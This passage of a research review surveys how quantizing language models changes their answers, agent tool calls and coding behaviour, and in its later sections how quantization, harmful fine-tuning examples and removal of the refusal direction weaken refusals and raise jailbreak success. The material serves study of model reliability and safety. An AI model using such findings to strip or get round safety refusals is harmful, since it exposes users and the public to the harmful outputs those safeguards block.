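Rounding a model's weights produces a slightly different model. Suppose a layer scores job candidates by multiplying motivation by 0.11 and intelligence by 0.24, and rounding turns both weights into 0.2. The layer now weights the two qualities equally for every candidate. Its ranking may be worse, but it is as repeatable and transitive as before. This isn't late noise, because rounding has changed the layer's preference without making it noisy.

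Random token choice is the closest match to late noise because it follows the same formula, but a user can remove it by setting the temperature to zero. Variation from batching also enters late, and averaging over many runs would reduce it. This variation matters mainly when two options are nearly tied, and batch-invariant kernels eliminate it. Stochastic rounding would count as late noise if a system applied it to activations while answering, with new random draws each time, but DeepSeek applies it to gradients during training, so it affects which model training produces.

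Activation rounding is harder to classify because, as Woodford warns, the distinction between early and late noise depends on how one describes the process. It is early noise for a single layer, because it alters the inputs before the layer adds them up, but late noise for the model's whole decision, because the model receives the prompt exactly and introduces the errors while processing it.

Activation errors can count as noise even though they repeat. In the simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the agent made each decision only once, so an error that varied irregularly from one decision to the next would have reduced its accuracy just as random noise did. Repetition makes such errors harder to remove, because the agent can't average them away by repeating the same computation. Raising the gain usually doesn't help either, so the remaining option is to use more bits.

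For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4's indexer with 4-bit activations, so training could adapt the indexer's choices to the rounding errors.

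## How much do a model's answers and actions change?

A quantized model can match the original's score and still answer many questions differently. If quantization turns 50 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, the score stays the same, but 10 per cent of the answers have flipped between right and wrong.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure. In its main comparison, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by at most about 2 per cent on seven benchmarks, but flipped up to 13.6 per cent of the answers. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips. The measure leaves out wrong answers that change to other wrong answers. Including them would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40 per cent.

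### Why flips nearly cancel

On four-option questions, one might expect more answers to change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three options that a wrong answer can change to is right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Small errors reverse narrow margins more easily, so wrong answers change more often. One 4-bit version changed 5.0 per cent of the original model's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

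At those rates, if a model started with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, 30 of the right answers would become wrong and 53 of the wrong ones would change. If a third of those 53 became right, the score would fall by 1.2 percentage points. If half did, it would fall by about 0.4 points. Dutta and colleagues found that typically more than a third of changed wrong answers become right, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

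Quantization therefore mostly changes answers in which the model had low confidence. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the same pattern in 4-bit GPTQ models, and builds on it to examine whether disagreement between two quantized copies can indicate a wrong answer.

Flips can matter even when the number of right answers stays the same, because people use language models for much more than multiple-choice tests. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models on 80 two-turn conversations, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out that accuracy depends only on the top answer, so it doesn't measure shifts in the underlying probabilities. For example, a stronger preference for pandas, like the one Masud and Shefa measured at 4 bits, could leave the model's favourite animal the same.

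### A larger test at 8 bits

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of three small models on all 307,900 decisions in their benchmark. The models pick from a list of answers, such as the departments that could handle a complaint, and give a probability for each option without writing any text.

| Parameters | Same top answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
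|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 98.92% | 1,185 | 1,240 | +0.018 |
| 2 billion | 99.00% | 1,105 | 1,101 | −0.001 |
| 4 billion | 99.19% | 948 | 1,002 | +0.018 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of decisions flipped. Agreement was lowest, at about 97 per cent, on rating questions, where neighbouring levels often have similar probabilities.

The two versions also ran on different software, which accounts for some of these flips. Yan and Guo tested the two causes separately on a sample of 1,200 decisions. For the largest model, switching only the software changed about 10 top answers, as did switching only the precision. Software can change the answers because, like batching, it can affect how the computer rounds and adds up the same numbers.

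Merging the small set of extra weights from fine-tuning into the main 16-bit weights, another routine step, had an effect of similar size, changing 0.45 to 0.68 per cent of the top answers. Retraining changed far more. Yan and Guo trained two versions of each model with different recipes, and the two disagreed on 6.6 to 8.8 per cent of decisions. A provider that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit weights may therefore change fewer answers than one that releases an updated model.

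### Correctness agreement

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a related measure, correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that both the original and the quantized model get right. If the two models have accuracies A₀ and A_q, their agreement C must satisfy

max(0, A₀ + A_q − 1) ≤ C ≤ min(A₀, A_q)

Two models that each score 60 per cent could thus share anything from 20 to 60 per cent of the questions as right answers. The flip rate follows from the same three numbers:

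flips = A₀ + A_q − 2C

The highest agreement that Rababah and colleagues found was 0.682, for a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. Agreement here is the share of questions that both the original and the quantized version got right. They say this implies a flip rate of 31.8 per cent, but that figure includes questions that both versions got wrong. The two versions' accuracies were 80.8 and 71.0 per cent, so only one version was right on 15.4 per cent of the questions.

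Even 15.4 per cent may be too high. Mistral-7B's accuracy drops by almost ten points between 16 and 8 bits, then stays level down to 4 bits. Vicuna-7B's accuracy rises by more than ten points at 8 bits. On Winogrande, a two-option test where every version scores close to chance, the originals and their 8-bit copies give the same answer only slightly more often than unrelated models with the same scores would. Rounding weights to 8 bits is unlikely to cause all this, and Yan and Guo found nothing like it. More likely, the originals and the quantized copies ran in different test setups.

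Comparisons among the quantized copies avoid that problem, and they show little change between 8 and 4 bits but a clearer loss at 2. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, scores 62.8 per cent on ARC at 8 bits, 62.0 at 4 bits and 54.2 at 2 bits. The 4-bit score is for the format with the higher agreement of the two tested.

### Agents that call tools

An agent acts over many steps, so an early mistake could ruin everything after it, or the agent could notice and recover. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* using τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and calls software tools, such as one that looks up an account. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools to control their own phone.

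Jang and colleagues tested two Gemma-4 and two Qwen-3.6 models on retail and telecom tasks, and two older Qwen-3.5 models on telecom alone. They rounded only the agent's weights, leaving its activations and the simulated customer at 16 bits. At each precision, each model attempted 114 tasks four times, for 456 episodes.

Quantization to 4 bits didn't significantly change any of the ten final scores. But it greatly changed what one model, Gemma-4-31B, did in the telecom tasks.

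| Gemma-4-31B, telecom | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools outside the agent's list | 649 | 554 | 1,646 |
| Share of all the agent's calls | 19.5% | 17.0% | 38.3% |
| Final score | 66.7 | 70.2 | 65.4 |

Nearly all these calls named real tools that only the customer could use. The 16-bit agent made the same mistakes less often, and just 3 of the 1,646 calls used a tool name it had never tried.

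In one episode, a customer couldn't send picture messages. Both versions of the agent worked out that the phone was on a slow network and told the customer which setting to change. The 16-bit agent had the customer run the checks on the phone, and solved the problem. The 4-bit agent tried to run two of these checks itself and repeated the failed calls until it reached the benchmark's limit of ten and failed the episode. One bad choice can therefore produce several of the 1,646 calls, so the count overstates the number of separate mistakes.

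The increase in stray calls varied from almost nothing to a factor of 4.6. Qwen-3.5-27B had the largest relative increase, but its stray calls rose only from 0.26 to 1.21 per cent of the total. The Qwen-3.6 models rarely made this mistake at any precision. At 16 bits, the other Gemma-4 model, a mixture of experts, made it about as often as Gemma-4-31B, but its stray calls rose by only 5 per cent. A high error rate before quantization is a warning sign, but it doesn't predict how much that rate will rise.

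### Why the final score barely moved

Gemma-4-31B averaged 1.45 failed calls per episode at 16 bits and 3.64 at 4 bits. Each version still succeeded in 55 per cent of its episodes that included a failed call, and the limit of ten failed calls gave it plenty of chances to recover. Five episodes reached that limit at 16 bits and 46 did at 4 bits, but the 4-bit agent would probably have failed many of those even without the limit.

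Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores with stricter limits on failed calls. When an episode with more than five failed calls counted as lost, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents grew from 1.3 points to 7.5. With a limit of two, the gap was 16.7 points. These figures come from existing logs, and a new run with a stricter limit would be a better test. Still, an agent that sends payments or deletes files may not be allowed even two failed calls.

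Jang and colleagues offer the same explanation that Dutta and colleagues gave for flips. Rounding adds small errors to the scores of the possible next tokens, and these errors reverse close decisions, so the agent more often makes mistakes it was already close to making. The logs don't include token probabilities, so they couldn't check directly how close the decisions were. A fixed bias toward the customer's tools, like the shift toward pandas, could also explain the results, since calls to all the commonly misused tools at least roughly doubled.

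A simple program repaired most of the damage without increasing the model's precision, by rejecting calls to tools outside the agent's list and asking the agent to try again. This cut the 4-bit agent's calls to unlisted tools from 1,646 to 82 and raised its score to 71.3, above the 66.7 that the 16-bit agent scored without the program.

### What a vendor's scores can show

NVIDIA (2026) published scores on the same telecom tasks, and on five other benchmarks, for its NVFP4 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

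| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 88.51 | 88.42 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 68.67 | 69.33 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 96.49 | 98.25 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 53.45 | 53.75 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 76.53 | 75.68 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 51.39 | 50.69 |

Three scores rose and three fell, all by less than two points. The biggest change, on the telecom tasks, corresponds to 112 successes instead of 110, out of 114. NVIDIA ran four of the six benchmarks only once, with random token choice turned on, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Jang and colleagues saw a change of about 1.5 points just from repeating a set of 456 episodes.

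The table is reasonable evidence that the conversion does little harm to overall scores. But it compares NVFP4 with a version labelled FP8, not with a 16-bit model, and DeepSeek's original V4 assistants already had 4-bit expert weights. NVIDIA also doesn't report flips or failed tool calls, so a customer can't tell whether the model's individual answers and actions changed.

### Coding agents

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave agents 115 competition programming problems and let them run their code up to five times before submitting it. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and the 24-billion-parameter Devstral, each at 16 bits and with weights quantized to 4 bits with AWQ and with GPTQ. Every agent tried each problem three times.

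No agent lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 27 of 345 attempts at 16 bits and 25 with AWQ. But the 16-bit version achieved 17 of its successes without running its code, while the AWQ version ran its code before all 25 of its own. GPTQ produced a similar shift, with 3 solutions submitted without running the code and 20 after running it at least once.

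Devstral, by contrast, tried to use the tool less often when quantized. Its rate fell from 42 per cent of problems at 16 bits to 27 per cent with AWQ and 21 per cent with GPTQ. Its failures also changed, with fewer programs crashing and more giving wrong answers or running out of time.

These agents solved so few problems that the test could easily miss a real loss of ability. The largest Qwen model's solve rate fell from 13.9 per cent to 10.7 with AWQ and 11.0 with GPTQ, a drop of more than a fifth in each case. The AWQ drop narrowly missed statistical significance when the team treated each problem as a single observation. The study's evidence that quantization changed how some agents worked is stronger than its evidence that their ability stayed intact.

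### Training the differences away

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerDistill*, found larger losses. They rounded the weights of three models to 4 bits with GPTQ, and each model's average score on five agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench, fell by about seven points. Their models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, were smaller than most of those Jang and colleagues tested, and the two teams used different quantization methods. Either difference could help explain why only one team saw scores fall on τ²-bench.

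Cui and colleagues then trained the quantized models to correct their own mistakes, with the original 16-bit model as the teacher.

1. The student attempts a task and fails. The system looks for a successful attempt by the teacher at the same task.
2. It compares how the two attempts changed the environment, finds the first point where they diverge, and returns the student to the moment before it.
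3. The teacher explains what the student overlooked. For example, the student may have tried to read a file before entering the folder that contains it.
4. The student tries again with this hint. If its action has the same result as the teacher's, the system keeps the correction.
5. Training then teaches the student to act that way without the hint. At all other steps, it trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities.

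| Average over five benchmarks | 16-bit | 4-bit, GPTQ | 4-bit, SteerDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.7 | 54.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 65.1 | 57.7 | 64.3 |

The method recovers most of the lost score. Some of the gain could come from the extra training itself, which the 16-bit models didn't get. Models with the same score can also make different decisions, and Cui and colleagues don't report how many individual outcomes still flip.

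SteerDistill also beat the reinforcement learning method QeRL on all three models. That comparison may be somewhat unfair to QeRL, because Cui and colleagues had to adapt it from NVFP4, the format its reference setup uses, to 4-bit integers.

### Bits, size, method and length

Fewer bits usually mean more changes, and losses often become severe at 2 bits. For Qwen3-8B, Cui and colleagues report an average score of 46.4 with 4-bit weights from GPTQ, 42.1 with activations also rounded to 8 bits, and 18.9 with 2-bit weights and 16-bit activations. SteerDistill raised the 2-bit score to 43.0, but that was more than ten points below the original model's score. On ordinary reasoning questions, 4-bit weights usually do much less damage. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on four benchmarks and found no drop larger than 3.1 points.

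Larger models tend to keep more of their answers when quantized. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.3 per cent of the right answers on MMLU for Llama 2 7B and 3.7 per cent for Llama 2 70B. The agent studies don't show this trend. Gemma-4-31B had far more problems than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5, and the largest Qwen coding model had the biggest drop in accuracy in its study.

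The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, changed 36.4 per cent of Yi-34B's right answers on MMLU. AWQ, which leaves activations at 16 bits, changed only 3.4 per cent, even though it rounds the weights to 4 bits.

A quantized model has more chances to diverge from the original on longer tasks. If it had a 99 per cent chance of matching the original at each step, independently of the other steps, it would match on all 100 steps of a task only 37 per cent of the time. Some of the other 63 per cent of tasks could still succeed, because agents can recover or reach the same result by another route. Steps also don't necessarily get less reliable as a task goes on. In Jang and colleagues' telecom tests, the 4-bit agent's rate of stray calls stayed between 1.3 and 2 times the 16-bit agent's from the early turns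 to the late ones.

*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) gives an example where task length and quantization method both matter. Existing versions of Qwen3.8-27B with 3 bits per weight or fewer match the 16-bit model on AIME's competition maths problems. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, they solve at most 72 per cent as many tasks as the original. Kim suspected that the usual calibration data, short pieces of web text, represented such tasks poorly, and instead used text from the 16-bit model's own agent sessions. The resulting models did about as well as the original on DeepSWE at 3 and 2.5 bits, but not at 2. The new method also encodes the weights differently, so the change in calibration text may not explain all of the improvement.

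Errors can also build up in the recurrent state, a running summary that some models update with every token. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that simple 4-bit rounding of this state made one model write about 63,000 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solve almost none of the problems. The paper's method kept answers close to their normal length and preserved accuracy.

### Rewording and resampling

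Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the precision, or even reverse the effect of precision. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models on 20 tasks in which a tool temporarily stopped working. The 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered 35 percentage points more often than the 4-bit version with one of five prompts, but 50 points less often with another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 8-bit version's advantage ranged from 0 to 20.2 points.

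The results also depended on which tasks Hu counted. Under one prompt, the 4-bit Llama model looked 17.5 points better than the 8-bit version when Hu scored each only on the tasks where it had no tool failure. The two tied when Hu scored both on the same tasks, and the 8-bit version was 28.3 points ahead when every task counted. With only 20 tasks, these numbers are very uncertain, but they are a good reason not to trust a comparison that uses a single prompt.

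A change that should have no effect can also alter the path an agent takes, though the new path may still lead to a correct result. Servers often save the results of processing a piece of text and reuse them when the same text comes up again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared agents with this cache switched on and off. The switch changed the agent's path in 36.2 per cent of cases at 16 bits, 61.3 per cent at 8 bits and 75.0 per cent at 4 bits. Many paths therefore diverge even at 16 bits, without quantization, but the quantized models in these tests were more sensitive to the switch.

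A model's score also varies between runs because its tokens are sampled at random. The largest Qwen coding model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three 16-bit runs, not much less than the roughly three points it lost to quantization. On small benchmarks, it can therefore be hard to tell whether a difference in score comes from 4-bit rounding or from random sampling.

Random and persistent errors are easier to tell apart in single decisions. Cui and colleagues returned a quantized agent to points where it had gone wrong and gave it four more attempts at each. Without hints, it found a correct action at only 9.6 per cent of those points, compared with 82.3 per cent with the teacher's help. The team tested only points where the agent had already failed, and didn't report how often the 16-bit model would have failed there too. But if most of these errors had been random,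 four more attempts should have fixed far more of them.

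## Does quantization weaken safety training?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and test this before release. But many people run a 4-bit copy that someone else made afterwards. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that people usually test these copies only for general ability. Ordinary benchmarks contain few requests that a model should refuse, so a copy's refusals could change a lot without affecting its scores.

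### What researchers measure

To measure refusal, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it turns down. Some report the attack success rate instead, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. Truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA contain questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. Tests of social bias such as BBQ contain questions about people from different groups. Some of these questions don't give enough information to answer, and a biased model uses a stereotype to answer them anyway.

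Researchers usually label the replies with another language model or with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, and the two methods can give very different results. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a 65-point gap between them for one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B.

A broken model can look dangerous. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, found that SmoothQuant made Gemma-7B produce only invalid or irrelevant replies. Two of their tests still recorded an attack success rate of 100 per cent, evidently because the classifiers counted nonsense as harmful. (They left this version out of their later analysis.)

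Other tests miss unsafe behaviour. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, gave a multiple-choice safety test to Llama-3.1-8B and to a copy whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. Both scored 73.9. Human raters, however, judged 91 per cent of the original's replies to provocative questions safe, but only 59 per cent of the copy's. The multiple-choice test measures whether a model can pick the correct answers to questions about safety, and that can stay the same when its behaviour changes.

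### Stable quality, fewer refusals

Kadadekar examines whether people can skip safety tests on a quantized model if it still writes well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models in four families. Most use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at levels from 16 bits down to about 2. Five use AWQ and six use GPTQ, all with 4-bit weights.

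Kadadekar scored the quality of each version's writing, mainly by comparing it with reference texts, and separately tested refusal, truthfulness and bias. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition. A tenth, Mistral-7B at 2 bits, missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

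| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
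| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Two of the other four, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused less often but also lost quality, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

The GGUF versions did much better at higher precision. Based on the AI judge's labels, which are separate from the refusal scores in the table, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in every version with five or more bits. The 4-bit GGUF versions also stayed within 3 points, although Kadadekar rejected one of the six after comparing all the safety results. The largest change was 8 points at 3 bits and 16 points at 2 bits, compared with 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

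Kadadekar also compared each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, the two scores were positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. Each model had only a few versions, so the individual correlations are uncertain, but they don't support a general rule that versions that write better are also safer.

A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and gave 90 per cent of them the same label as the first judge had. None of the ten cases in the table changed category. Still, the study has one author, its largest models have about 7 billion parameters, its prompts were all single requests in English, and no human checked the labels.

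The 8-point gains in quality are also suspicious, because rounding to 4 bits shouldn't make a model write better. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions with different software from the AWQ and GPTQ ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from the software, for example from how it presents the prompt.

### Why the studies disagree

The quantization method that best preserves safety in one model can be the worst for another. Kharinaev and colleagues wrote 1,067 provocative questions and measured the share of safe replies from two models. The methods they tested included QUIK, which keeps some important weights at higher precision, and QuIP# and AQLM, which round groups of weights together.

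| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, % safe | Mistral-7B, % safe |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. These rankings rely on an AI judge, but human raters also found the QUIK version of Llama as safe as the original. They judged 79 per cent of the replies from the 2-bit QuIP# version safe, down from 91 per cent. Harmful replies accounted for about half of that drop, and gibberish for most of the rest.

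Calibration data can matter far more than the number of bits. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat with three methods that also fine-tune the model on example conversations. They used only ten examples at a time, either harmless ones or harmful requests with harmful answers. Before quantization, the model's attack success rate was 0.3 per cent.

| Method | Harmless examples, 8-bit | Harmless examples, 4-bit | Harmful examples, 8-bit | Harmful examples, 4-bit |
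|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 83.2% | 85.3% |

Going from 8 bits to 4 added at most 6 points, while switching to harmful examples added more than 40. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues note that even slight fine-tuning can weaken the safety of an unquantized model. Their comparison doesn't include a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same ten examples, which would have separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of quantization.

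The 42.4 per cent rate reported for AWQ at 4 bits comes from a test with unusual sampling settings meant to draw out harmful answers. The original model's rate under those settings was apparently already 29.8 per cent, so AWQ added about 13 points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization-aware training, which includes LLM-QAT and QLoRA, generally preserves more safety than post-training quantization, as long as the examples are harmless. Al Hakim and colleagues cite the same study as finding the opposite. The study's results don't support a general rule either way, since LLM-QAT preserved slightly more safety than AQLM, a post-training method, and QLoRA preserved much less.

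Al Hakim and colleagues call the earlier evidence on post-training quantization inconclusive. In their tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 8-bit formats FP8 and LLM.int8() usually stayed close to the original. The 4-bit methods did more harm, especially outside English. GPTQ barely changed Qwen-2.5-7B's share of safe replies in English (from 87.1 to 87.0 per cent), but lowered it from 81.3 to 74.5 per cent in Korean and from 81.4 to 72.3 per cent in Arabic.

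Model size may explain some of the disagreement. In Kadadekar's table, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost more than 60 points under AWQ and GPTQ, the 3-billion-parameter Llama lost about 20, and Mistral-7B lost 12 to 16. But these models also differ in other ways, and Kaya found much smaller changes in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

### Bias and truthfulness

Whether quantization seems to increase social bias depends on how researchers measure it. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. One type of test compared the probabilities a model gave to a stereotyped sentence and to one that contradicted the stereotype. Heavier quantization brought the models closer to having no preference, but it also lowered the probability of both sentences, so Marcuzzi and colleagues concluded that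 the models had become less certain, not less biased.

When the models had to write an answer, stereotypes and unfair decisions tended to increase slightly. On BBQ questions without enough information to answer, where a score of zero means no bias, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with AWQ at 4 bits and to 13.0 at 3 bits. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 2.2 at 16 bits to 1.6 with AWQ at 4 bits.

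In the same study, toxic language became less common after quantization. On one test, Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 56.5 per cent to 25.6 per cent with GPTQ at 4 bits. Heavier quantization also made replies less useful, so a drop in toxicity may be partly because the model follows instructions less well.

There is less evidence on truthfulness. Kharinaev and colleagues asked models factual questions and gave them three passages, only one of which was relevant. Llama's answers contained the correct fact 68 per cent of the time at 16 bits and 67 per cent with 4-bit AWQ. Mistral's score fell from 72 per cent to 52 per cent with QUIK, which also hurt its safety most at 4 bits. Kharinaev and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jin and colleagues, in which quantization left social bias largely unchanged but GPTQ at 2 bits significantly reduced truthfulness.

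### Would any error of the same size do this?

Two of these studies tested 4-bit GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B and got opposite results. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 21 points in Kadadekar's study, while in Kaya's the model complied with 5 points fewer jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The studies used different prompts and software, but Kaya's more general explanation is that every quantized copy has its own rounding errors, which determine whether it refuses more or less often.

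Kaya tested this on three small models in two settings. In the forced start, the researcher writes the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model continues from there. In the free start, the model receives a jailbreak prompt and begins the reply itself. The table shows how much more often each model complied after simple rounding to 4 bits.

| Change in compliance (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
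|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant. The AI judge missed many harmful replies that hit the length limit. Based on Kaya's own labels, Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points, but with so few labelled replies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 33.

Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests that Kaya had taken from a set written to look like jailbreaks, so the model hadn't simply become safer. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

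Kaya also checked how much the labels change when nothing important has changed. In the forced start, 8-bit copies got a different label from the original on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, as flips often do on ordinary benchmarks. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that safety has shifted.

Kaya tested whether the particular rounding errors mattered by adding altered errors to the 16-bit weights, as Masud and Shefa did for the panda preference. Kaya also halved and doubled the errors. Of the six random versions, three shuffled the real errors and three used noise drawn from a bell curve.

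| Errors added to the 16-bit weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| The real errors | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Twice the real errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The random versions had an average effect close to zero, so errors of this size do not generally push a model in the same direction. The effect of the real errors grew roughly in proportion to their size. The shift is therefore a fixed bias of one quantized copy, like the stronger panda preference.

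Six random versions allow only a rough estimate. For Llama, individual versions changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions averaged about half the real shift. A single author also conducted the study and labelled the replies alone.

Changes in behaviour did not track the number of bits or how well a copy predicted text. MXFP4 hurt prediction most in all three models but didn't significantly change Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the forced start. Half of Llama's rounding errors barely affected its predictions but reduced its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. The popular 4-bit GGUF format didn't significantly change the behaviour of Qwen2.5-3B or Llama, which agrees with the small changes Kadadekar found for that format.

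### How refusals can change when little else does

One possible explanation is that refusal depends on a few weights that rounding happens to damage badly. Kaya and Kadadekar both cite Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Removing that direction produces the kind of copy that gave so many unsafe replies in Kharinaev and colleagues' tests. But a single direction can depend on many weights, so this finding doesn't show that refusal depends on only a few.

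Kadadekar looked for vulnerable parts of the model by picking out the 5 per cent of neurons in each tested layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests. These neurons had 1.4 times as much quantization error as the rest. The ratio was no higher in the dangerous versions than in the others, so it can't explain which versions lost their refusals.

Quantization hardly changed the refusal direction. Kadadekar measured the cosine similarity between the directions before and after quantization, which equals 1 when two directions are identical. It stayed above 0.97 in every version, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

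This is possible because of how researchers usually find the direction. They take the average activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

r = a_harmful − a_harmless

If rounding adds the same shift d to the activations for every request, the shift cancels:

(a_harmful + d) − (a_harmless + d) = r

The direction is the same, but every request now sits at a different point along it. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 1.0 on this direction. After a shift of −0.2, a request that used to score 1.1 scores 0.9, and the model complies.

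Kaya measured these positions and found that they explain only part of the change. In the forced start, rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations toward compliance by 0.80 on average. MXFP4 moved them by 0.61 and one random version moved them by 0.66, but neither clearly made the model more compliant.

Quantization methods that minimize average error can also damage rare behaviour. GPTQ minimizes the total squared error over its calibration text, which may contain few harmful requests or none. Suppose one of 1,000 calibration inputs is a harmful request. One way of rounding gives an error of 0.1 on every input, for a total squared error of 10. Another gives 0.09 on the ordinary inputs and 1.0 on the harmful one, for a total of about 9.1. GPTQ would use the second because its total is lower, even though its error on the harmful request is ten times as large.

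This can't be the whole explanation either, since simple rounding uses no calibration text and still shifted two of Kaya's three models.

### Preserving and repairing refusals

One remedy is to take safety into account while quantizing. Al Hakim and colleagues give each weight θ a score,

SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ)

where I_safe measures how strongly small changes in the weight affect the model's loss on a set of harmful requests, and I_gen does the same for ordinary instructions. The constant β sets how much the second counts. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4.

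In their main tests they kept 60 per cent of the weights at 16 bits. That averages 11.2 bits per weight before counting scale factors, so most of the memory savings are lost. Keeping 20 per cent at 16 bits averages 6.4. On one set of harmful prompts, the 20 per cent version of Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for the original model.

The 60 per cent version raised Llama's share of safe replies in Korean to 66 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the original model and 10 per cent with ordinary AWQ. If the method only preserved the original's behaviour, the figure should be about 15 per cent, so something else must have changed too. The model may look safer because it refuses more in general, as Kaya's Llama did.

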